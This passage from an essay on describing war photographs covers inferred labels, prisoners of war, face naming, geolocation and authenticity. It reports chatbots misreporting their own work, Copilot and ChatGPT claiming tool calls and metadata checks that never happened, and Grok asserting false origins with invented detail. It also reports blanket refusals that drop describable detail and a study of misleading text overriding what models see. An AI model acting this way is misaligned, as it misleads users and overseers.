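> A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket in the courtyard of a block of flats. Another man stands behind him, holding a rifle. The building's upper floors have collapsed, and there is smoke.

The rewrite also changes "over" to "beside", since kneeling over someone suggests tending or mourning them. No claim received the verdict "attribute", but a user's message could change that. If a user uploads the picture with the message "This is my street after yesterday's air strike", the model can treat the user as a source and write, "You say that an air strike hit this street yesterday." It would still leave out the claims about a son and a missile, because the user mentioned neither.

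### Is anything purely visible?

Someone could object that the table doesn't really separate seeing from inferring, because "building" and "smoke" are also interpretations. The grey haze could be dust or steam, the rifle a replica, and the flats a film set. A viewer recognises a blanket only because they have come across blankets before. If every description depends on background knowledge, the line between visible and inferred claims may seem arbitrary.

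There is no sharp boundary between what is visible and what is inferred. Van Miltenburg cites earlier work that divides image description into levels, from concrete physical attributes up to abstract context, with each level building on the one below. A describer still has to stop at some level. A blind reader learns nothing useful from "a grey area above a brown area", and "the aftermath of a massacre" could make that reader believe in a crime that never happened.

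A claim can be treated as visible if competent viewers with different loyalties would agree on it from the image alone, without relying on the caption or anything they remember from the news. Competent viewers know what the things being described usually look like. The viewers should include supporters of each side in the war, because each side has reason to notice the other's unsupported claims.

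By this standard, the kneeling man, the rifle and the collapsed floors are visible, but the air strike is inferred, because a supporter of the air force could say a gas explosion caused the damage and nothing in the picture would refute it. If viewers from both sides could not tell whether the haze was smoke or dust, the describer should write "smoke or dust".

Agreement among viewers doesn't show that a detail is visible, because they may share an assumption. People on both sides of a war might agree that the kneeling man is related to the person under the blanket, simply because relatives often kneel beside the dead. Van Miltenburg and colleagues make this point in a heading, "Consistency is no substitute for truth." They cite a system that predicted how people would rate strangers' faces for traits such as responsibility and emotional stability. Even if people rate a face consistently,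 the person pictured may not have the trait. The workers who described the man with crossed arms as a boss also agreed with one another.

Describers can catch many of these errors by asking a second question, which is whether the claim could be false while the picture looked the same. The kneeling man would look no different if he were a neighbour or a medic, so "relative" fails this test. Applied strictly, the test would also rule out "rifle", since a good replica looks the same. It works only if the describer limits it to alternatives that are reasonably likely in the setting. Neighbours and medics are common in damaged courtyards, and replica rifles are rarer there, though a training exercise might use many of them. Judging what is likely takes background knowledge, so the test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

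Disagreement can also mislead. A partisan might insist that the blanket covers a doll and that the scene is staged. If any objection were enough to remove a claim, the most stubborn viewer would decide what the description contained. An objection should therefore count only if it is based on something in the image or on a plausible alternative that the image leaves open. The possibility of a doll is another reason to write "shape", but no reason to doubt that a man is kneeling. Whether someone staged the scene is a question about the photograph's authenticity, which viewers cannot settle by agreeing on what it shows.

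It is also unclear who counts as competent when a claim takes expertise. Most people would see a rusty object with fins where Mathewson saw mortar ammunition. OHCHR treats the analysis of weapons, wounds and gunshots in images as interpretation. Analysts may do it to guide an investigation, but establishing facts in legal proceedings is a job for forensic or subject-matter experts. In court, lay witnesses can generally testify only to facts they personally observed, while expert witnesses can also give their conclusions.

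A model may recognise more weapons than most people do, but its user often has no way to tell a sound identification from a guess. The model should therefore mark the identification as inferred and describe the visible features it is based on. "A rusted object with fins at one end, possibly a mortar round" gives a specialist features to check and remains useful even if the identification is wrong.

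Finally, a series of descriptions can mislead even if every claim in it is visible. Van Miltenburg looked at 697 pictures described with the word "baby" and counted 504 white babies, 66 Asian babies and 36 black babies. Workers had mentioned ethnicity for 5 of the white babies (about 1%), 3 of the Asian babies (about 5%, sometimes by labelling the mother) and 4 of the black babies (about 11%). The numbers are small, but workers seem to have treated white babies as the default. A system could do the same with weapons, mentioning rifles in pictures of one side's fighters and leaving them out for the other's. Sorting the claims in a single description would not reveal this, so a developer would have to compare descriptions of many similar pictures from both sides.

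## Describing people: status, identity, feeling and death

Many ordinary nouns for people in a war imply something about their legal status, their loyalties or what they have done. Most of the errors fall under van Miltenburg's six categories of inference, but they matter more here because one noun can determine whether a reader thinks a killing was lawful. In each row below, the tempting wording would be acceptable with the right source.

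| Tempting wording | What the image might support | What would justify the stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| "A civilian runs across the street" | "A man in jeans runs across the street; no weapon is visible" | A reliable source on who he is |
| "An enemy soldier sits on a tank" | "A man in camouflage with a white armband sits on a tank" | A caption naming his unit, and a reader who shares the writer's enemy |
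| "A grandmother comforts her grandson" | "An older woman has her arm round a boy" | Someone who knows them |
| "A terrified woman flees" | "A woman runs with her mouth open" | Her own account |
| "A dead man lies in the road" | "A man lies face down in the road, with blood beside his head" | Injuries nobody could survive, or a witness who checked |
| "A fighter surrenders" | "A man holds his hands above his head, facing two men with rifles" | A witness, or a caption from one |
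| "A killer stands over his victim" | "A man holding a pistol stands beside a man on the ground" | An investigation, or footage of the shooting |

### Fighter or civilian

Describing someone as a "civilian" assigns them a legal status, which the law of war defines by exclusion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains its reading of the law in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). Under this reading, everyone in a war between states is a civilian except members of the armed forces and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. In a civil war, people whose continuing role in an organised armed group is to fight are not civilians either.

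A photograph can't show that someone belongs to no armed group. Members of irregular groups often have no uniform or identity card, as the ICRC points out, and a rebel commander who takes off his uniform to visit relatives remains a lawful target. A gun doesn't prove that someone is a fighter, either. A civilian who fights off soldiers who are looting or murdering is still protected from attack. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, civilians who join the fighting remain civilians and lose only their protection from attack, for as long as they take part. The man with the rifle in the courtyard could therefore be a civilian, and the kneeling man could be a fighter.

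A uniform is better evidence, though not proof. Article 39 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bans armies from wearing the enemy's uniform during attacks. Article 44 allows for combatants who cannot distinguish themselves from civilians, but requires them to carry their weapons openly.

Under Article 50(1) of the same treaty, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. A developer might conclude from this that a model should write "civilian" whenever it is unsure.

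That would misuse the rule, which tells soldiers what to do when they don't know whom they are facing but doesn't establish who that person is. A soldier who wrongly holds fire may lose an opportunity or face extra danger, while one who wrongly fires kills somebody the law protects. The ICRC restricts its guidance to the conduct of hostilities and adds that the standard of doubt for targeting is not comparable to the one in criminal trials. Under Article 45 of the same treaty, a captured person who took part in the fighting is presumed to be a prisoner of war if he claims that status or appears entitled to it, until a tribunal decides. The same man might benefit from one presumption before his capture and another after it, though nothing about him has changed.

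A describer can also leave out the person's status, whereas a soldier must either fire or hold fire.

Guessing the status of an unidentified dead person does harm either way. Calling the person a civilian suggests that the attack may have been a crime, and "fighter" suggests that it was not. Others may also repeat the guess. Every Casualty's *Victim status* sets out the Article 50 definition for people who record war deaths, who need evidence about each victim that a model's choice of noun cannot supply. "Civilian" can also mislead when it describes a group. A court chamber quoted by the Case Matrix Network held that a population remains civilian even if some non-civilians are present, provided it is predominantly civilian, but a reader who sees "a civilian crowd" in a description will probably assume that everyone in it is a civilian.

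"Unarmed" needs similar care because a coat can hide a pistol. "No weapon is visible" is accurate and worth including when the picture shows armed people nearby.

### "Militant" and "terrorist"

Reuters and the BBC both restrict the word "terrorist". Under the Reuters handbook, journalists may write about terrorism in general but must attribute the word when applying it to a particular person, group or event. The BBC's editorial guidelines advise journalists to describe what happened and use more specific words, such as "bomber" or "kidnapper", because "terrorist" can hinder understanding.

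The BBC's suggested alternatives have included "militant", but in October 2023, after criticism of its reporting on Hamas, it stopped using that as its default word for the group's members. It said it would describe Hamas as an organisation that the British government and others had proscribed as terrorist.

These policies are for journalists, who usually know which group they are writing about, but a model looking at an uncaptioned photograph doesn't. "Militant" is less condemning than "terrorist", but it still identifies the person as a member of an irregular armed group. "Gunman" suggests that he has shot or threatened someone, while "a man with a rifle" implies neither that nor membership of a group.

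Critics of such policies argue that neutral words hide the moral difference between soldiers and people who set out to murder civilians. This is a serious argument about news reports, where the journalist can establish who died and how. It hardly applies to a description of a man on a roof, because the picture doesn't show what he has done. If a reliable caption identifies him as a member of a named group, the model should give the group's name and the source. If the user then asks whether the group is a terrorist organisation, the model can say which governments list it as one.

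### Side, family, feeling and death

Flags, armbands and lettering on vehicles are the best visible evidence of which side someone is on. An AI system should report them and can usually identify them, since recognising a flag takes only general knowledge. It should write "a man with a Ukrainian flag on his sleeve" rather than "a Ukrainian", because foreign volunteers also wear the flag of the army they join, and faces are not evidence of citizenship.

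"Boy" and "young man" can describe the same teenager, but readers may see a boy as a child in danger and a young man as a potential fighter. If his age is unclear, the describer can write "a teenager or young man". The describer should use the same terms for people on both sides.

The describer tends to choose family words based on people's age differences and how they touch. It should use these words only if the user or a caption gives the relationship.

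Descriptions of emotion can be too literal as well as too speculative. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which people who use screen readers, software that reads text aloud, counted facial expressions among the important details of a picture. "The corners of her mouth point upwards" would serve them badly. A describer can use ordinary words such as "smiling" and "crying" when the face is clear, but should not supply a cause or an inner state. A man with tears on his face may be grieving, relieved or standing in smoke, so "mourning" goes too far.

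Everyone in a photograph is motionless, so stillness is not evidence of death. If a person's injuries leave no doubt that they are dead, the describer should say so plainly. Otherwise, the describer should report the person's posture and any visible blood without calling them dead, because a relative may read the mistake: "A man lies on his side with blood on his shirt. The picture does not show whether he is alive." Calling him "wounded" would also be an inference, since the blood may be someone else's.

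Whether someone is a victim or a perpetrator depends on events that a single photograph rarely shows. When one man kneels and another stands behind him with a rifle, many readers will assign these roles even if the description avoids the words. The best remedy is to describe more of the visible detail. "Holding a rifle" could mean that the rifle points at the kneeling man's head or at the ground, and these suggest very different scenes. Whether the kneeling man's hands are tied also changes what the scene suggests.

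### Prisoners of war

Even an accurate description of prisoners can harm them. Under Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention, states must protect prisoners of war from insults and "public curiosity". The drafters were probably thinking of prisoners paraded through jeering crowds, according to the UK government's *Public curiosity in the 1949 Geneva Conventions*, but pictures now reach far more people.

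The ICRC's 2020 commentary on the Convention interprets the rule broadly. According to Euromaidan Press' *No, Ukraine’s videos of Russian POWs do not contravene the Geneva Convention* (2022), the commentary defines the "public" as anyone not directly involved in handling the prisoners, including other members of the force that holds them. Exposure can take the form of photographs, recorded interrogations, letters or other private data, on any channel. The outlet is Ukrainian and its headline defends its own side's videos, but its summary of the commentary works against that argument.

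A photograph of a prisoner can be worth publishing because it can prove that he is alive and show how his captors are treating him, according to a paper on the ICRC's website. But it can also humiliate him, endanger his family and make it harder for him to go home. The paper recommends that media normally not transmit images in which individual prisoners can be identified.

Article 13 binds states, not AI systems. In *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity* (2022), ICRC legal adviser Mahnad asks media outlets for restraint over both captured and killed combatants, and asks social media companies to act as well. A model that describes a picture privately to one person is not broadcasting it. But if the same model described thousands of pictures for a public archive, including prisoners' names would make each man searchable.

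The model should describe bound hands, blindfolds, bruises and the behaviour of guards, because these details bear on how captors treat a prisoner. By default it should leave out details that could identify the prisoner, such as the name on a uniform, the number on an identity card or the text of a personal letter, even when they are legible. A war-crimes investigator may need those details, so a developer could allow them in a closed system with controlled access.

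The model does not first need to work out whether the person is a prisoner of war. A man with tied hands might be a captured soldier, a detained civilian or a suspected thief. The UK government notes that civilians in enemy hands have the same protection under Article 27 of the Fourth Convention. "A man with his hands tied" is therefore the more accurate description, and it is enough to call for the same caution.

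### How models have labelled people

Automatic captions used to fail in cruder ways. *Understanding and evaluating harms of AI-generated image captions in political images* (2023), published in a Frontiers journal, collected 1,000 pictures from the politics sections of news outlets including Al Jazeera, the BBC and *The New York Times*. It captioned them with the December 2021 version of Microsoft's Azure service and compared selected results with the outlets' own captions.

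The system described South Sudanese refugee children queuing for breakfast as "a group of children playing drums", and migrants resting on their way to Mexico City as "lying on the beach". It captioned a photograph of two Afghan journalists showing their wounds from a beating by Taliban fighters as "a man flexing his muscles". According to the study, that last caption is not mistaken but misses the point of the picture. That is generous, since "flexing" gives the pose a purpose it did not have.

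The study also reports that, among some pictures containing guns, the system mentioned the gun only when the people were not European. In another picture, it described a stick beside a possibly dark-skinned child as a gun. These cases are disturbing, but the examples were chosen for what they illustrate, and the study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often the system treated groups differently. A developer would need paired tests to measure this in a current model.

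The study's main argument is that generic captions can harm people as much as stereotyped ones do, by erasing what is happening to them. When a lifeboat brought refugees and migrants ashore in Kent, the caption read "a group of people on a beach", which could also describe people on holiday. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) had already listed five kinds of harm to the people pictured: erasing them, stereotyping them, demeaning them, denying them the chance to identify themselves, and treating the link between looks and group membership as natural.

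A caption can be specific about objects and general about people, which makes the choice between generic and specific captions easier than the trade-off presented in the Frontiers study. Mentioning the visible lifeboat, wounds and queue would have restored most of what the captions lost, without any guess about who was a refugee.

More recent models make fewer such blunders but may add subtler assumptions. In *Bias in the Picture*, Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025) built a benchmark of 1,343 news images, each with an open-ended question. A language model drafted the reference answers and labels for age, gender, race, occupation and sport, and five trained annotators checked them. Fifteen vision-language models then answered the questions. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, graded the answers for accuracy, bias and faithfulness to the image, and was instructed to penalise stereotypes without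 visible support.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias (lower is better) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 86.0 | 15.2 | 79.0 |
| Aya Vision | 83.8 | 9.8 | 56.8 |
| Phi-4 | 80.0 | 17.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.2 | 9.5 | 69.0 |

Phi-4 had the best faithfulness score of the fifteen models but the second-worst bias score. Qwen2.5-VL had the least bias. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this to its avoidance of demographic claims, which also made its answers less informative. Questions about occupation, the category closest to "soldier" or "medic", produced the most bias. Across all fifteen models, the published bias scores average about 21 for occupation, 18 for gender and 9 for race. LLaMA 3.2 received both its highest faithfulness score (87.3) and its highest bias score (30.7) on occupation questions. An answer can evidently match the picture well and still add an assumption about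 the person in it, so a developer who checks only for invented objects will miss these assumptions.

The exact scores are less reliable than this general pattern. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that GPT-4o has its own biases. Annotators also judged race and gender from the pictures for the reference labels, so a model that sensibly declined to guess could lose marks for accuracy. The images came from general news in 2024, on topics from healthcare to foreign policy, so the results are only indirect evidence about war photographs. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

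### Whether to describe appearance

If developers responded to these findings by having models say nothing about skin colour, gender or disability, many blind people would lose information that sighted people get at a glance. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users, all of whom were non-binary, transgender, Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. Eleven often wondered what people looked like and wanted that information available. One, Tracey, argued that if a sighted person gets clues from a photograph, "we should be given comparable information".

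Others worried that always mentioning a person's skin colour draws every reader's attention to something a sighted viewer may barely notice. Participants had also seen software misdescribe people. Microsoft's Seeing AI app guessed ages and genders, and it described Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, as a 35-year-old woman in some pictures and a 50-year-old man in others.

The 25 participants split over whether AI should describe appearance that may indicate race, gender or disability. Six wanted features that do this released, nine wanted developers to address the risks first, and ten doubted that the features were appropriate at all. They agreed far more about wording, with 24 preferring concrete details, such as skin tone or hairstyle, to identity labels when the describer can't confirm someone's identity. Two participants had reservations because they felt that a sighted describer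 who assumes someone's identity but doesn't mention it is withholding something. Another, Hoang, asked what "medium skin tone" means to a person who has never perceived colour.

The researchers recruited largely through activist networks and asked mainly about social media, where a describer can often ask the person pictured how they want to be described, but nobody can ask the kneeling man. This makes the preference for concrete details even better suited to war photographs, where a wrong ethnic label can make someone appear to belong to the wrong side of the conflict. "A woman in a black headscarf" gives a blind reader roughly the same information as a sighted one, and lets both draw their own conclusions about her religion.

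Clothing and equipment usually matter in a war picture, so a model should include them by default. Skin tone matters less often. A model could mention it when the user asks or the picture's subject makes it relevant, and should then do so for everyone in view. Mentioning it for only some people risks treating white people as the norm, as the workers who captioned Flickr30K seem to have done.

### Putting names to faces

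Developers have firmer rules about naming people. Anthropic's developer guide states that Claude cannot be used to name people in images and will refuse to do so. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit facial recognition databases built without the consent of the people in them, a rule that limits what customers may build rather than what a model will answer.

Sighted readers recognise a president immediately, but readers who rely on a description may not learn who is pictured if the model refuses to name faces. The Azure system in the Frontiers study could name prominent politicians, but it described Vladimir Putin's meeting with Emmanuel Macron in February 2022 as "men with suits sitting at a table". A model can recover much of this information from other evidence. If a reliable caption or a nameplate identifies a politician, the model can give the name and say where it came from.

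The case for refusing to name someone in a photograph is stronger when the person is unknown to the public. A false match could label a bystander as a war criminal, and a correct one could expose a soldier's family to reprisals. But the model only needs to withhold the name. If it answers "I can't help with images of real people", it also leaves out details it could have described, such as a rifle, tied hands or a ruined building.

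The hardest request may come from someone who uploads a picture of prisoners and asks whether one of them is her brother. Additional Protocol I recognises families' right to know what has happened to their relatives. Guessing from a face would serve that right poorly, because a wrong answer could give her false hope or end her search. The model can describe each man's clothing, position and visible injuries, so that she or someone else who knows her brother can compare them with what they know of him. It can also direct her to the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency, which the treaty lists among the channels for information about missing people.

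## Stating place, date and authenticity

Nothing visible in the courtyard photograph shows its date or city. Users still ask chatbots for both, often because they suspect the photograph is miscaptioned, meaning that it is real but presented with the wrong place, date or event. In the summer of 2025, people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, about several photographs of hungry children in Gaza. The pictures were only days old, but Grok said they were from other countries and earlier years.

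### The photographs from Gaza

Abdel Kareem Hana took the first photograph for AP in Gaza City on July 26, 2025. It shows a distressed girl in a crowd of people trying to get food. An X account posted it the next day with a correct caption, and the post got more than five million views. According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), Grok described the picture to users as showing a girl from Iraq's Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State group near Sinjar mountain on August 10, 2014. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) records another answer, in which Grok changed the date to August 11 and credited a named Reuters photographer. The exact dates and the photographer's name made the answers look researched, but the dates contradicted each other.

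DW disproved the claim with a reverse image search, which compares a picture with others online. The search led to AP, whose database gives the time and place. The photograph is one of a set of eleven from the same community kitchen, and another AP picture shows the girl from a different angle. Dirga also checked the Reuters photographer's 2014 pictures and found no match. Grok posted a correct answer on July 28, naming Hana and Gaza City, but a day later it again called the picture "confirmed as a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS in Iraq".

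A second dispute began when US senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs and a user asked Grok what year they were from. Grok answered that they showed malnourished children in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traced them to AP's image library. Jehad Alshrafi had photographed two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful on July 23, 2025, in Gaza City's Shati refugee camp. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* quotes a Belgian broadcaster that credits an AFP photographer, Omar al-Qattaa, with photographing Yazan in the camp on the same day. Both agencies may have visited the boy. The two accounts give the same child, place and date, so only the photographer is in doubt.

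Al-Qattaa photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City on August 2. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025), an AFP article, reports that Grok said the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni girl, in October 2018. AFP could refute this from its own photographer's work and from Mariam's mother, who said the girl's weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to nine. Grok eventually admitted the error, then repeated it the next day. When AFP tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, it also placed the picture in Yemen. Mistral trains Le Chat partly on AFP's articles, but that evidently did not help it match a new AFP photograph to its caption.

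People used Grok's answers to attack those who had posted the pictures. Users filled the replies to Sanders with Grok's claim, and others accused the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation for sharing the picture of Mariam. People also accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation over another of al-Qattaa's photographs, which Grok had also placed in Yemen in 2016. DW found many people citing the girl's supposed Iraqi origin as evidence that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. In these cases Grok discredited true captions, whereas fact-checkers usually worry that a chatbot will endorse false ones.

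Nobody outside the company knows why Grok made these errors. Adam Berry, an AI expert who spoke to Dirga, suspected the cause was an instruction in Grok's published prompts to assume that media viewpoints are biased, but that would not explain Le Chat's answer. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethicist quoted by Orsini and Mahieddine, pointed out that correcting a chatbot does not change its training data, which may be why the errors came back.

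### Why resemblance is weak evidence

Dirga found one picture among Reuters' 2014 coverage, by a different photographer, of a Yazidi girl who vaguely resembles the girl in Gaza. If such a resemblance misled Grok, it was poor evidence, because photographs of hunger and flight tend to look alike. Bayes' rule shows how little a resemblance proves. Writing *R* for "the new picture resembles the famous one":

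$$\frac{P(\text{same picture} \mid R)}{P(\text{different picture} \mid R)} = \frac{P(\text{same picture})}{P(\text{different picture})} \times \frac{P(R \mid \text{same picture})}{P(R \mid \text{different picture})}$$

If the odds that a picture is a copy of the famous one start at 1 to 999, and one in twenty unrelated pictures of hungry children resembles it, then a resemblance multiplies the odds by 20, to a probability of about 2%. An exact match is much stronger evidence, because unrelated pictures almost never share every fold of cloth and every background face. If an exact copy appeared online before the claimed date, that date is wrong.

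Many chatbots have searched for photographs in a way that finds similar pictures instead of copies of the same one. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a 2025 test of seven chatbots by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Most seemed to describe the picture in words and then search for those words. One OpenAI model mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, because the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both.

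Fame makes misidentification more likely, because a model has probably seen a well-known picture, place or person far more often in training than an obscure one. Most of the chatbots the Tow Center tested identified Pope Leo in a new photograph as one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and then inferred the wrong date from that mistake. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), two models confused a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town with a more famous one in New Zealand.

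### How well models now locate photographs

Later models are much better at working out where a photograph was taken. Anthropic tested models on 6,000 Flickr photographs without search or other tools. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested models for Bellingcat on 52 photographs that had never appeared online. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) used ten photographs from staff phones for its test in *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026).

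| Test | What counted | Strongest results |
|---|---|---|
| CJR, 2025 | Correct place, date and photographer | 14 of 280 answers across all chatbots |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Distance from the true place | Claude Mythos Preview: median error 37 km; 23.7% of guesses within 1 km |
| Postma and Ramalho, October 2026 | Distance from the true place | Top models: more than half within 25 km; several models put at least 10 of 52 within 1 km |
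| 澎湃新闻, November 2026 | Distance from the true place | ChatGPT: median error 0.39 km; 6 of 10 within 1 km |

These results show that a current model's estimate of the country or region deserves attention, but they don't show a steady improvement from row to row, because the tasks and pictures differ. Anthropic compared its models with the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, a game about locating street scenes. Those players have a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough because the players had a different set of pictures and could look around each scene.

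A median error of 37 km is excellent for a holiday picture, but in a war it can put a ruined building on the wrong side of a front line. The distance is nearly the length of the Gaza Strip. Postma and Ramalho found that no model was close to perfect at identifying the exact spot. Models can also make large errors on easy pictures. The Paper's fact-checkers rated a street beside the Los Angeles Hall of Justice as the easiest of their ten pictures, but Gemini placed it in Japan.

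Models may perform worse on war photographs than these tests suggest. *LocationAgent* (2026) warns that public test pictures may already be in a model's training data, and that street-view images differ from pictures taken in a crisis. Postma and Ramalho avoided the first problem by using unpublished photographs, and Anthropic got similar results with pictures newer than its models' training data. The second is harder to avoid. Shelling can remove the shop signs and rooflines that a model relies on.

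The distance tests also leave out the date. In the Tow Center's test, chatbots did better on places than on dates. A street's appearance may date a photograph to within a few years, and shadows can help to check a claimed time. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a 2018 method correctly flagged 91.5% of falsified photographs by comparing a shadow with the sun's expected position. But the sun returns to almost the same position a year later, so a shadow cannot distinguish an attack on a city this May from one last May.

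A correct location can also do harm. Anthropic studied the skill of locating photographs because military targeting depends on it. If someone uploads a picture of a family sheltering in a cellar, a model that gives coordinates without being asked could expose the family. A description seldom needs to be more specific than the town, and it should give the sign, landmark or source that supports the location.

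### Full Fact's trial

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has tested chatbots on fresh claims, before anyone had published a correction. From February 2026, its reporters took claims they were about to debunk, wrote a neutral question about each, and put it to the models both before and after their article came out. They tested Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), all through an API, the interface that software developers use to access a model.

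In five months Full Fact identified 39 major errors. It gives no total number of answers, so the count does not yield an error rate, and claims that need a fact-checker are harder than most. Many of the errors concerned pictures and footage, including these from the war with Iran or other material about Israel and Iran:

| What the material was | What chatbots wrongly said it was |
|---|---|
| A fire near Glasgow's central station | A fire in Tel Aviv (Grok, ChatGPT) |
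| A fire in Saudi Arabia in 2022 | A fire in Tel Aviv during Iranian missile attacks (Grok) |
| A fake image of an Iranian children's funeral | A real photograph (Grok, Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | A real photograph (Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| A fighter jet shot down in a video game | Israel's missile defences (ChatGPT) |
| A scene from an Egyptian television series | A real Israeli soldier knocked over by a blast (ChatGPT) |

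In its answer about the Glasgow fire, ChatGPT named an Israeli news outlet, a street in Tel Aviv and a date in October 2024. These details made a wrong answer more convincing, as Grok's dates for the girl in Gaza had. Four of the five models also confused a London march in September 2025 with one by the same movement in May 2026, which suggests they could easily confuse two attacks on the same city.

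Some models corrected their answers after Full Fact published its article, often citing it. But Grok still called the human chain real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Publishing a correction therefore helps, but developers can't rely on it to fix every later answer.

OpenAI replied that testing through the API did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience, and objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that cannot open a link has not seen the picture and should say so. Confidently identifying the picture anyway is still a serious error. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through an unrepresentative channel, and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. But Google retested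 after Full Fact had contacted it, when a chatbot with search could probably find the published articles, so the retest reveals little about how the chatbot would respond in the first hours of a rumour.

Chatbots do better when the web already contains the answer. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported on a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and repeated falsehoods uncritically less often than search engines did. The stories were in words, which a text search can find more easily than an uncaptioned picture.

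### What "the photo shows" takes for granted

"The photo shows the children's funeral" implies that a camera recorded a real scene and that the scene was that funeral. Changing "shows" to "may show" hedges only the second claim. If the image is fake, a model that uses either wording has presented it as real without considering whether it is.

"Image" is a safer noun than "photo" because it also covers generated pictures, and "depicts" commits the writer to less than "shows". A model could write "The image depicts people in black standing around small coffins," which remains true if an AI tool made the picture. Beginning every description with a warning about AI would cast doubt on genuine pictures of atrocities for no reason, and readers would soon ignore the warning.

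Models also judge authenticity poorly, mistaking real photographs for AI-generated ones and fake images for real ones. All the authentic press photographs in the Tow Center's test had appeared in the news, yet every model called at least one of them AI-generated. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters picture of destruction in Gaza partly because its search had not found a copy. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both identified a fake protest image as genuine, although AFP (2025) found that one of Google's own Gemini models had created it.

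The wording should therefore depend on what the model has to go on:

| Evidence available | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Only the image; nobody has asked whether it is real | "A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket." |
| Only the image; the user asks whether it is real | "I can't tell from the image alone whether a camera recorded this scene." |
| Visible oddities | "The letters on the banner don't form words. AI-generated images often have this fault, but heavy compression can also cause it." |
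| A fact-checker's finding | "Full Fact reports that this picture is fake. It depicts people forming a chain around a power plant." |
| A provenance record read by software | "A signed record in the file states that an AI tool generated the image." |

A provenance record is information attached to a file about how the file was made. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera, editing program or AI tool can write such a record and sign it cryptographically. A valid signature ties the record to the holder of a particular signing key and shows that neither the record nor the image has changed since it was signed. A record from a trusted camera is good evidence that the camera produced the file, but it doesn't rule out a staged scene, a photograph of a screen or a wrong caption added later. The record's date is only as reliable as the camera's clock.

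A missing provenance record proves nothing, because many cameras don't create one and screenshots usually don't preserve it. Some AI companies also place a watermark in their images, a hidden pattern that their software can detect. A detected watermark is strong evidence that the company's tool generated or edited at least part of the picture. A picture with no detectable watermark may still be AI-generated, because other tools don't add that mark and later editing can damage it.

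Because metadata usually doesn't reach the model, separate software has to read the record and pass on the result. The model should then report only checks that took place. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot claimed to have extracted metadata from a screenshot that had none and to have run searches on three services. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, but the picture came from an earthquake in Myanmar. The Paper found the same problem in newer systems, which claimed to have used map tools. ChatGPT later admitted that it had never called Google Earth's three-dimensional terrain matching. A developer can prevent such claims by checking the answer against the log of tools the model used.

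### Text that arrives with the image

Most pictures reach a chatbot with useful text, such as a post, a caption or the user's question. In *When Social Media Images Need Words*, Hughes and Bao (2026) had three models caption 204 images from crisis posts, with and without the accompanying post. Some of the images, such as radar screenshots and evacuation notices, mean little without words. Adding the post made Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL more accurate, mainly because they misidentified fewer things and made fewer mistakes about the type of scene. The posts also sometimes led both models to add more details that the image did not support. BLIP, an older model, often just repeated the post.

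False text can override what a model sees in a picture. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ConText-VQA, a set of 920 multiple-choice questions about everyday pictures. All eleven models had answered every question correctly before the researchers added a message arguing for a wrong answer. For a picture of a flying bird, one message claimed that the bird was perched, citing its "stationary posture and the lack of motion blur". After one such message, accuracy fell by 48.2% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 84.6% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o-mini only 16.3%.

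The average overstates the danger for current systems, because the models are old, the researchers switched off their extended reasoning, and few users write messages designed to defeat a model. The range between models is more useful than the average because it shows that the weakness is not inevitable. An instruction to check the answer against the image helped the four commercial models a little, by 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points.

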